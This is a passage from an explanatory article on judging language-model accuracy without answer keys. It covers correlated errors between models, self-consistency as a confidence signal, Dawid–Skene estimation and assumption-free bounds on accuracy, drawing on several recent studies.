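Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. If each model misses 20% of questions, both are wrong on 4% of questions when $\rho = 0$, on 10.4% when $\rho = 0.4$, and on 20% when $\rho = 1$.

Larger panels don't escape the problem. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) contains a short proof that random variation in a vote stops shrinking at a fixed level if errors stay correlated, however many voters join. The same idea gives the number of independent voters that a panel of $N$ models is worth:

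$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority vote was right on 72% of items, compared with roughly 94% predicted for independent voters with the same error patterns. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%. Statistical models that weight the voters recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed.

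### Shared wrong answers across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of correlated errors. The team took models' answers to multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. For each pair of models, they kept only the questions both had missed and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. This restriction matters because two accurate models agree mostly by being right.

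| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong option, if models picked at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong option, observed average | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

The random rates differ because Helm's questions have four options and most of Hugging Face's have ten.

Random picking is a weak baseline for shared errors, because question-writers try to make wrong options tempting, and one tempting option could attract many models that have nothing else in common. The comparison therefore doesn't show why models share errors. The cause hardly matters to an evaluator without an answer key, who can't distinguish three models that chose the same wrong option from three that are right.

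Kim and colleagues then found that models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for these two factors. On Helm, their regression implies that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option about 52% of the time if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Some models from different companies make almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though the team knew of no published connection between them.

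Faulty answer keys may partly explain why shared errors rise with model accuracy. If the key is wrong and two good models both give the true answer, the test counts their agreement as a shared error. This is also why model consensus can help find mistakes in keys.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracy, whereas Fleiss' kappa uses letter frequencies. Chance agreement here is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On four-option questions, that is about 81% for two models with 90% accuracy and 33% for two with 50%. The measure therefore doesn't count agreement as similarity when it comes merely from both models being accurate. It also uses the probability each model gives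 to each option, when available. The team sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets they used.

The two studies are not fully independent, because Goel's 130 models come from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Their models are also old by now. More recently, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times what a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of language models. The count is small, and the models may have given different wrong answers, but no vote among them could have been right on those problems.

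### One model's answers as the key

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Models less accurate than the key model generally scored too high, especially those from the same company, while more accurate models scored too low.

An example shows how both errors arise. Suppose the key model is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60 and misses all 20 questions that the key model missed. If it chose the same wrong option as the key model on 12 of those 20, it matches the key on 72 questions. A stronger model is right on 90, and the 10 it misses are all among the same 20. It matches the key on 80 right answers and perhaps 6 wrong ones, so it scores 86, and it loses credit for the 10 questions that it got right and the key model got wrong. The two models' scores differ by 14 points, although their true accuracies differ by 30.

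Amiri-Margavi and colleagues' "reliability" score has this structure, because it compares a majority vote with the answers of the model that wrote the questions. Their 92% for Claude's questions could overestimate or underestimate accuracy for these reasons.

The problem remains when the model marks answers directly instead of writing a key first. Goel and colleagues had nine models use their own knowledge to mark free-text answers from 39 others. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

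### When one model agrees with itself

An evaluator with only one model can ask it each question many times. *Self-consistency* is the share of the model's answers to a question that match its most common answer. For example, if 45 of 50 answers are B, self-consistency is 0.9. Many systems use this share as a measure of the model's confidence.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether agreement goes with correctness, using 265,000 answers. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course put questions to three sizes of GPT-4.1 (nano, mini and the full model), 50 times each. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding then compared self-consistency with whether the most frequent answer was right.

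The link was positive in all twelve comparisons but mostly weak. Ding measured it by *rank correlation*, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and rises towards 1 as their orderings become more similar. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME.

The GPQA figures show how this affects someone who trusts an answer whenever at least 80% of the samples agree. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

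| Model | Right, all questions | Questions with 80% agreement or more | Right among those | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | about 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | about 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | about 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | about 35% |

GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the questions where its samples agreed this strongly. Its samples agreed on most questions whether the answer was right or not, so keeping only the agreed answers raised the share of right ones by four points. The same rule raised that share by 14 points for mini with step-by-step reasoning.

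Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, mini's most frequent answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions. Agreement across fifty samples with the options in a fixed order can therefore reflect a tendency to pick a particular letter.

Ding acknowledges weaknesses in the design. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody logged which version of each model they used, or when. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions. GPT-4.1 was again more self-consistent than mini (0.89 against 0.82) but no more accurate, though 48 questions were too few to confirm that its self-consistency was a worse guide to correctness than mini's.

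A further check sampled three Claude models ten times on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most self-consistent, reaching 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, but 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the answers that reached 80% agreement were wrong and the rank correlation was 0.74, so self-consistency was a fairly good guide to correctness for that model. The absolute scores should be treated with caution, because Opus was right on only 58% of the questions, which is surprisingly low for a 2026 model on GPQA. Ding suspects that a minority of the items are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys.

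Ding also compared the Claude models' mistakes with GPT-4.1's. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed, when their general letter preferences would have produced about 5 matches. Sonnet matched GPT-4.1 on 10 of their 14 shared misses. Opus matched it on 6 of 12, which could be chance.

### Why samples agree on a wrong answer

Repeated samples might agree on a wrong answer just because the question makes that answer likely each time, or the samples might be linked in some further way. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to separate these possibilities in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*.

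For each question with a wrong consensus, they set aside one batch of 50 samples and used the other batches to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and measured how strongly the simulated samples agreed when their consensus was wrong. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in the real batches on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME.

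So a consistent tendency to give one wrong answer is enough to explain most of the wrong consensus. It also explains why more samples don't help. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the wrong answer B 60% of the time, a vote over 50 samples picks B about 99% of the time.

The unexplained agreement on AIME may have arisen because different students used different prompts, which could make the pull vary between batches. A simulation that included this variation produced more than enough agreement to fill the gap. Zhang and colleagues also ran five open-weight models themselves under one fixed procedure, and the steady pull accounted for nearly all the agreement on both benchmarks. This result fits the explanation but can't confirm it, because the models and the procedure both changed.

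### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal specialists had reviewed. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. If this figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it may somewhat overstate their agreement, because a question that only one model missed counts as 100%.

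A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model was right on about 75%, so the team's conclusion that consensus does not improve reliability is too harsh. Without an answer key, an evaluator wouldn't know to pick Gemini. Correlated errors did make the vote much less accurate, since 15 independent models, each right 75% of the time, would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

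Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, because if fifteen models guessed independently at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Some of the shared failures come from problems with the questions rather than a misconception about the law. Among the hardest items, some referred to a document that the models never received, one depended on a recent court ruling, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A benchmark reviewed mostly by one specialist per field will contain a few defective questions.

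### Where agreement does better

Agreement has tracked correctness best in mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies each solve a problem once. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the models were unanimous 85% of the time, and 99.5% of their unanimous answers were right. When they disagreed, their vote was right only about 73% of the time. On two years of AIME problems, every unanimous answer was right, although there were at most 34 of them.

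Agreement is better evidence of correctness when a question has many possible answers. Two models that both get a four-option question wrong will choose the same wrong option a third of the time by chance, whereas two that get an AIME problem wrong have hundreds of wrong numbers to choose from. Accordingly, Ding's rank correlations were higher on AIME than on GPQA for every model. In Liu's experiment, unanimous answers on GPQA were right only 76.9% of the time. That is probably 20 of 26 questions, and 26 is too few for a precise estimate.

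An open answer format doesn't guarantee independent errors, however. Several solvers can make the same mistake and reach the same wrong number. When Chen gave models the GPQA questions without the answer options, the share of questions that every model missed rose to 12.7%. One reason must be that the models could no longer guess the right answer from a list.

Liu's weakest result, that only 70.2% of unanimous answers on MMLU-Pro were right, should carry little weight. A fault in how the experiment read or marked the answers seems likelier than Liu's explanation, which is that the benchmark's many options (up to ten per question) force wrong answers to match. More options should make accidental matches rarer. The four-model vote also scored 46% on this benchmark, while Chen measured 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four, on its own.

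Asking different models helps more than asking one model repeatedly. In Liu's data, the correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. On AIME 2024, a vote among four models, with one answer each, got 70% of the problems right, compared with 43% for a vote among 32 samples from a single model.

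The further gain from picking models carefully is modest. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge true and false claims, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and that share rose slightly with a second way of reading the activations. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose panels of five models whose writing differed most in structure, measured by how poorly their texts compress together. These panels gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than panels of similar ability.

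### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between any two models is as informative as a mismatch between the majority and the question-writer, and it can expose errors that nobody was looking for. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software migration in which one model translated a piece of code wrongly, and the error was noticed only because a second model, tried to save money, produced a different translation. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that, on three benchmarks of general knowledge and arithmetic, the probability a second model assigned to the first model's answer predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

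A model's contradictions can also reveal its errors. Gorbett and colleagues pair opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models accept both, they share an error that anyone can detect without knowing which claim is true. The check misses models that accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Disagreement is a sensible guide to which of the hundred statistics questions a statistician should read first. For Claude's questions, that means 14 of the 100. Reading only those 14 would leave the other 86 unchecked, and any shared misconceptions would be among those 86.

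### Applying the result to questions without a key

Suppose an evaluator runs the test on a benchmark and finds that 95% of unanimous answers are right. To claim the same for new questions, the evaluator has to assume that the ratio of right to wrong among unanimous answers stays the same. If the models are unanimous and right on a share $r$ of questions, and unanimous and wrong on a share $w$, then

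$$\text{share of unanimous answers that are right} = \frac{r}{r + w}$$

Harder questions lower $r$, and questions built around a popular misconception raise $w$. Either change makes 95% an overestimate. For example, the result for Liu's panel was 99.5% on MATH-500 but about 77% on GPQA, so the MATH-500 result would have been a poor estimate for GPQA.

The new questions would therefore need to resemble the benchmark in subject, difficulty and format, including the number of options, and to contain similar traps. Questions written by a language model may fail this condition, because the model's own errors can shape both the question and the options.

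The models must also be the same, including the version, prompt and sampling settings. In Ding's table, 80% agreement corresponded to 72% accuracy for one model and 52% for another on the same benchmark.

If a public benchmark's questions and answers were in the models' training data, the models will agree on correct answers they memorized, and this source of agreement disappears on new questions. Errors in the benchmark's answer key also distort the measured link between agreement and correctness.

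Liu offers a formula that predicts the accuracy of a vote to within about three percentage points on average. Using it still requires an answer key to measure two of its inputs, the models' average accuracy and the correlation between their errors on the questions at hand. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out shared errors among claims that two models had both accepted. Given one shared error and one true claim, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 64–66% of the time on new datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

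An evaluator without a key can still compare unanimity rates. If the models were unanimous on 60% of the benchmark but 86% of the new questions, something has changed and the old figure no longer applies. Equal rates would be reassuring but prove little, because $r$ can fall while $w$ rises by the same amount. The evaluator can detect that only with expert labels on some of the new questions.

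## Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Some statistical methods aim to estimate accuracy without expert labels. They treat each rater's error rates as unknown and find the rates that best explain the pattern of agreement. The best-known method comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records when the true entries are unknown. The raters can also be language models that answer questions or mark other models' answers.

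The method assumes *conditional independence*, which means that, given the true answer, one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely. Two accurate raters will still agree often because both are usually right, but they must have no other reason to agree. Language models violate this assumption because they share errors more often than they would by chance. The practical question is how much this distorts the estimates.

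### Three raters on yes/no questions

Suppose three models answer yes/no questions with accuracies $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree on a share

$$q_{12} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

of the questions. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the three pairs agree on 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62 of the questions. An evaluator without an answer key knows only these three agreement rates and has to work backwards.

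The algebra is simpler with $d = 2a - 1$, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The formula above then becomes $2q_{12} - 1 = d_1 d_2$, and the three agreement rates give

$$d_1 d_2 = 0.48, \qquad d_1 d_3 = 0.32, \qquad d_2 d_3 = 0.24.$$

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only the first model:

$$d_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

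So $d_1 = 0.8$ and $a_1 = 0.9$. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives the other two values of $d$, 0.6 and 0.4, so the evaluator finds the other two accuracies, 0.8 and 0.7, also without using any true answers.

However, $d_1 = -0.8$ also solves the equation, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These fit the data equally well, because reversing every model's answers to yes/no questions doesn't change how often the models agree. To rule them out, the evaluator has to assume that the models do better than guessing. That assumption is usually safe, but less so for questions built around a popular misconception.

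With three or more answer options, there is no mirror solution in theory, because models that are usually wrong scatter over several wrong options. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, prove that the data then determine every accuracy, even if all the models do worse than guessing. For three models that each give one answer to questions with $K$ options, their result amounts to

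$$a_3 = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K-2} \times \frac{u - (q_{12}+q_{13}+q_{23})/K + 2/K^2}{q_{12} - 1/K}$$

where $u$ is the share of questions on which all three agree. For yes/no questions, $K - 2$ is zero and the formula breaks down. The proof needs a further assumption, that each model's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options. Real models tend to make the same wrong choices.

Even when the assumptions hold, small samples can produce impossible accuracy estimates. With 100 questions, an agreement rate of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.05. If the third pair's agreement rate happened to be 0.57 instead, the first model's estimated accuracy would be 102%.

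Dawid and Skene's full model lets each rater's error rate depend on the true answer. Each rater has a table showing how often it gives each answer when a particular answer is true. No simple formula gives these tables, so the method estimates them with the *EM algorithm* (short for expectation–maximization). The algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It uses this guess to fill in each rater's table, then uses the tables to recalculate how probable each answer is for each question. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

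The second step gives more weight to accurate raters. Suppose the current accuracy estimates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and yes and no are equally common. The first model says yes to a question and the other two say no. The odds in favour of yes are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.96,$$

so the best model's vote almost balances the other two.

### Two raters and two populations

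Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two raters are enough if they examine two populations in which the condition is not equally common. Their raters are tests that come out positive or negative, so two tests have four possible combinations of results. The shares of the four add up to 1, so each population provides three independent numbers and two populations provide six. There are also six unknowns: two error rates for each test (false alarms and missed cases) and the share of people with the condition in each population. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations.

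Hui and Walter applied this method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Their data covered 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 at a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. They could check these miss rates against 362 patients in the sanatorium study whose tuberculosis had been proven by bacterial culture. Among these patients, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively.

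The match is impressive, but checking it required culture results, the equivalent of expert labels. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Independence is less obvious for two skin tests, since a patient whose skin reacts weakly might test negative on both. The culture results showed that both tests rarely missed a case, so shared misses couldn't have distorted the estimates much.

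An evaluator could copy this design by having two models mark the answers of a strong system and a weak one. But the strong system's mistakes would probably be harder to spot, so the markers would miss a larger share of them, and the markers' error rates would differ between the two sets.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses both classical designs to check a program's predictions against error-prone human labels. The designs require either three annotators who do better or worse than guessing, or two annotators and two groups of examples.

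### What shared mistakes do to the estimates

Suppose the three models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 now also share a misconception that makes all three wrong on a fifth of the questions. On the rest they err independently, as before. Their true accuracies fall to 0.72, 0.64 and 0.56. But they always agree on the affected fifth, so their agreement rates rise to 0.792, 0.728 and 0.696. The same calculation as before now gives

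$$d_1^2 = \frac{0.584 \times 0.456}{0.392} \approx 0.68$$

and estimated accuracies of about 0.91, 0.85 and 0.78. Each estimate is about 20 points too high. The models got worse, and their estimated accuracies went up.

If the models had all been right on that fifth because the questions were easy, their answers would have agreed at the same rates. Their true accuracies would have been 0.92, 0.84 and 0.76, close to the estimates. With more raters, an evaluator could detect that the errors aren't independent, but still couldn't tell whether the models were all right or all wrong on that fifth.

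The statistics questions that Claude wrote leave the same ambiguity. The three answering models were unanimous on 86 of the 100 questions and split two to one on the other 14. If the models were equally accurate, erred independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, they would need an accuracy of about 95% to agree this often. If all three gave the same wrong answer on each of 15 questions and otherwise erred independently, they would agree about as often at an accuracy of about 80%.

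When only some of the raters share errors, the method can also rank them wrongly. For example, if three models are each right on 80% of yes/no questions, and the first two always give the same answer while the third errs independently, each of the first two will agree with the third on 68% of questions. The method then estimates an accuracy of 100% for the first two and 68% for the third. Torrance (1994) described this effect in a master's thesis on diagnostic tests, where the method underestimates the error rates of raters who share mistakes and overestimates those of independent raters. An evaluator who included two versions of one company's model could therefore distrust the only independent model on the panel.

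The same problem occurs in real data. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, report how GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 each labelled 1,000 responses as toxic or harmless, and which labels experts settled on. They don't apply the Dawid–Skene model, but they publish how often each of the eight possible combinations of the three models' labels occurred, which is enough to solve the Dawid–Skene model by hand.

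| | Dawid–Skene estimate | According to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are toxic | 51% | 65% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4 | 92% | 82% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 73% |
| Accuracy of Claude-2 | 66% | 53% |

The estimates match the frequencies of all eight combinations of the models' labels almost perfectly, so the labels alone don't reveal a problem. All three models called the same 14.2% of toxic responses harmless, about three times the 4.5% expected if their errors were independent. The method counts most of these shared errors as correct labels, but it still ranks the three models correctly.

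Gorbett and colleagues found a similar failure when they used a Dawid–Skene estimate as an upper bound on how often two models both accept the same false claim. On IMDB film reviews, the actual rate exceeded this bound for most pairs of models.

### Without assumptions, any accuracy fits

Chen and colleagues drop the assumption that models' errors are independent, because language models share training data and much else. They ask what one can infer from a panel's labels about the share of items with some property when the errors may be related in any way. In an evaluation, the items are answers and the property is correctness.

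Let $\theta$ be the true share of right answers. Let $p(u)$ be the share of answers that receive a particular combination of verdicts $u$, such as "pass, pass, fail". This combination has some frequency $f_1(u)$ among right answers and $f_0(u)$ among wrong ones, so

$$p(u) = \theta f_1(u) + (1-\theta) f_0(u).$$

The evaluator can observe $p$ but not $\theta$, $f_1$ or $f_0$. The result is that every $\theta$ from 0 to 100% is compatible with every possible $p$. The proof takes two lines:

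1. Let $f_1 = f_0 = p$, so that right and wrong answers receive each combination of verdicts equally often.
2. Then $\theta p(u) + (1-\theta) p(u) = p(u)$ for every combination $u$ and every $\theta$.

The verdicts might be unrelated to correctness, and then we can't use them to estimate how many answers are right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics isn't new and present the result as a guide to using such panels carefully.

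Even if a panel of good models gives right answers more passes than wrong ones, an evaluator needs to know how many more. Assuming only that right answers receive at least as many passes as wrong ones doesn't help, because the two could still receive equally many. Assuming that right answers receive strictly more doesn't help either if the difference can be arbitrarily small.

The 86 unanimous answers to Claude's multiple-choice questions could all be right or all be wrong, so agreement alone is not enough to estimate their accuracy.

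Suppose a procedure uses only the panel's verdicts to produce a 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy, and its guarantee must hold however the models' errors are related. The verdicts could look exactly the same at any true accuracy from 0 to 100%, so the interval must include each value at least 95% of the time. It can miss 0% at most 5% of the time and 100% at most 5% of the time, so it must include both at least 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the procedure must return the whole range from 0 to 100% in at least 90% of samples.

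This argument doesn't depend on the number of answers, so a larger sample doesn't help. If software reports a narrower interval for accuracy from verdicts alone, the extra precision comes from an assumption, usually independence, and the interval has its stated 95% coverage only if that assumption is true.

### Bounds from outside knowledge

The range narrows once the evaluator knows something about the panel's error rates. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of right answers it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose the evaluator knows that a panel has sensitivity of at least $s$ and specificity of at least $t$, and that it passes a share $w$ of all answers.

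The passed answers include at least a share $s$ of the right ones, so $w \geq s\theta$. The rejected answers include at least a share $t$ of the wrong ones, so $1 - w \geq t(1-\theta)$. Rearranging both gives the bounds that Chen and colleagues derive:

$$1 - \frac{1-w}{t} \;\leq\; \theta \;\leq\; \frac{w}{s}$$

If the lower bound comes out below 0 or the upper one above 1, the evaluator uses 0 or 1 instead.

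Suppose a panel passes 86 of 100 answers and rejects 14. If it passes at least 90% of right answers, then at most $86/0.9 \approx 96$ answers are right. If it also rejects at least 60% of wrong answers, then at most $14/0.6 \approx 23$ are wrong. Accuracy therefore lies between about 77% and 96%. If the evaluator knows only that the panel rejects at least 20% of wrong answers, up to $14/0.2 = 70$ could be wrong, and the lower limit falls to 30%. The lower limit is sensitive to specificity, the share of wrong answers the panel rejects, because it depends on how many wrong answers the panel passed.

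These bounds hold however the models' errors are related. They do not account for sampling error, and the minimum rates normally have to come from expert marks on a sample of answers.

Knowing how often unanimous answers are right can also set a lower limit on the majority answer's accuracy. If the three models are unanimous on 86% of questions and at least 77% of those answers are right (the figure Liu measured for a different panel on GPQA), the majority answer is right on at least $0.86 \times 0.77 \approx 66\%$ of all questions. Relying on this limit requires evidence that the 77% figure applies to these models and questions.

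Evaluators often take such rates from a benchmark, and the bounds sometimes show that the rates are wrong for a new set of answers. Suppose two graders each had a sensitivity and specificity of at least 90% on a benchmark. On a new set of answers, the first passes 86%, which implies an accuracy between 84% and 96%. The second passes 60% of the same answers, which implies an accuracy between 56% and 67%. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one of the benchmark rates must be wrong for the new answers. Overlapping ranges wouldn't prove that the rates are right.

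In the toxicity data, GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of the responses toxic. Its measured sensitivity (the share of toxic responses it caught) was 79.5%, and its specificity was 87.1%. These figures put the true share of toxic responses between 49.7% and 70.7%, a range that includes the experts' 65%. The other two models were less accurate, and adding their bounds didn't narrow the range. Chen and colleagues then replaced the measured rates with cautious lower estimates to allow for sampling error, which widened the range to 46.8–74.4%. This range is much less precise than the Dawid–Skene estimate of 51%, but it still includes the experts' figure.

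An evaluator should also record which model gave which verdict. If Chen and colleagues had known only how many of the three models called each response toxic, the range would have been 34.8–73.1%, because they could not have relied on GPT-4 more than on Claude-2. For a second set of 28,194 responses, only the counts remain, and the range is 55.4–100%.

### Why label-free weighting can still work

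An experiment published in October 2026 seems at first to contradict these results. Rozza and colleagues had nine small open models, each with at most 3 billion parameters, answer 1,560 questions from public benchmarks of general knowledge, science, common sense and arithmetic. They used a simplified Dawid–Skene model that gives each language model a single accuracy and assumes that errors are independent and evenly spread. For each of ten random splits of the questions, they used the EM algorithm to estimate the nine accuracies from one half, without labels, and tested the resulting weighted vote on the other half.

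Each model gave eight sampled answers per question, and the weighted vote took the share of samples that went to each candidate answer. A model with estimated accuracy $\pi$ received the weight

$$\log \frac{\pi\, m}{1-\pi}$$

where $m$ is one less than the number of candidate answers. The weight is zero for a model that guesses and negative for one that does worse.

| Method | Labels used to build it | Correct |
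|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | No | 63.0% |
| Sampled answers with equal weights | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | To choose the model | 75.0% |
| Same weighted vote, accuracies measured with labels | Yes | 76.2% |
| Weighted vote, accuracies estimated without labels | No | 76.9% |

The label-free vote did as well as the one that used labels. After allowing for the choice of questions and for refitting, the difference was 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 2.0. Rozza and colleagues rightly don't claim that the two methods are equivalent, since the interval also includes a half-point advantage for labels.

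This is consistent with the work of Chen and colleagues, who showed what the data establish without assumptions. Rozza and colleagues made assumptions that were good enough for weighting the models on this benchmark, even though they were false. When two of the nine models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than independent errors would produce. Adding shared errors to the statistical model slightly lowered the vote's accuracy.

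Weighting the models' votes also takes less information than estimating their accuracy, because weights matter only when the models disagree. If all nine choose the same wrong answer, no set of positive weights can correct the vote, so ignoring such errors doesn't make the vote worse. But each of these errors lowers the accuracy that an evaluator is trying to estimate. In the example with the shared misconception, the estimates of 0.91, 0.85 and 0.78 were far too high, but they ranked the models correctly.

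Rozza and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested two other label-free methods of estimating each model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Both methods ranked the nine models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true accuracies, but they overestimated every model's accuracy, one by 10 points on average and the other by 14. An evaluator could use either method to choose the best of the nine models, but not to report that model's accuracy.

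The weighted vote also gave no reliable estimate of its own accuracy. The probability it assigned to its chosen answer averaged 99.1%, but only 76.9% of the answers were right. Rozza and colleagues know the second figure because the benchmarks came with answer keys. Without the keys, they could have computed the same weights and answers, but they could not have learned that the method had worked.

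With one answer per model, a bad solution had a higher likelihood (the usual measure of how well a statistical model fits) than the good one on all ten splits. The bad solution treated the best models as the worst, and its vote was right only about 9% of the time. The team's usual starting values led the algorithm to the good solution, but a search for the best fit would have found the bad one.

The method was also fragile with small panels. The team tried all 84 possible panels of three models with a setting that counted each model's eight samples as one piece of evidence instead of eight. The method collapsed on 58 of the panels, where its accuracy averaged 15.8%. It never collapsed with the usual setting and starting values. An evaluator can often spot a collapse without labels, because the weighted vote differs from the most popular answers on many questions. Flagging panels where the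 two agreed on less than 40% of questions caught 54 of the 58 collapses, with two false alarms. This check wouldn't detect errors that most of the models share.

Some newer label-free methods for combining LLM judges model how the judges depend on each other, while others still assume independence. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates how well each judge distinguishes good items from bad ones, assuming that the judges' ratings are independent given the item's quality. It uses the order of the rating scale, so it has fewer parameters to estimate than the Dawid–Skene model, which needs a 25-entry table per judge for a five-point scale. Ahn proves that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy when both models' assumptions hold. On three benchmarks, AGORA's scores correlated better with human ratings than those of the other methods tested. However, correlation measures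 how well the scores order the items, so it would be the same if every score were one point too high.

### Errors that an evaluator can prove without labels

When models give different answers to the same question, at least one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. The three models split two to one on 14 of Claude's questions, so at least 14 of their 300 picks are wrong, and their average accuracy is at most 286/300, or 95.3%. The estimate of about 95%, which assumes independence, is close to this maximum.

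The same reasoning applies to one model that answers a question twice. In Ding's test with shuffled options, GPT-4.1 mini's most frequent answer changed with the order on 65% of the questions, so it must have been wrong for at least one order on each of those questions.

A claim and its negation can't both be true. If a model accepts both in 12 of 100 such pairs, it has made at least 12 mistakes in 200 verdicts, so its accuracy is at most 94%. Consistency doesn't set a lower limit on accuracy, because a model can be perfectly consistent and wrong every time.

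Such pairs also give a lower limit on the errors that two models share. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models judge 100 pairs, and on 10 of them both accept the false claim. On 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, which proves a shared error. On the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the evaluator can't prove a shared error. The evaluator can therefore report a shared error rate of at least 6%, although the true rate is 10%.

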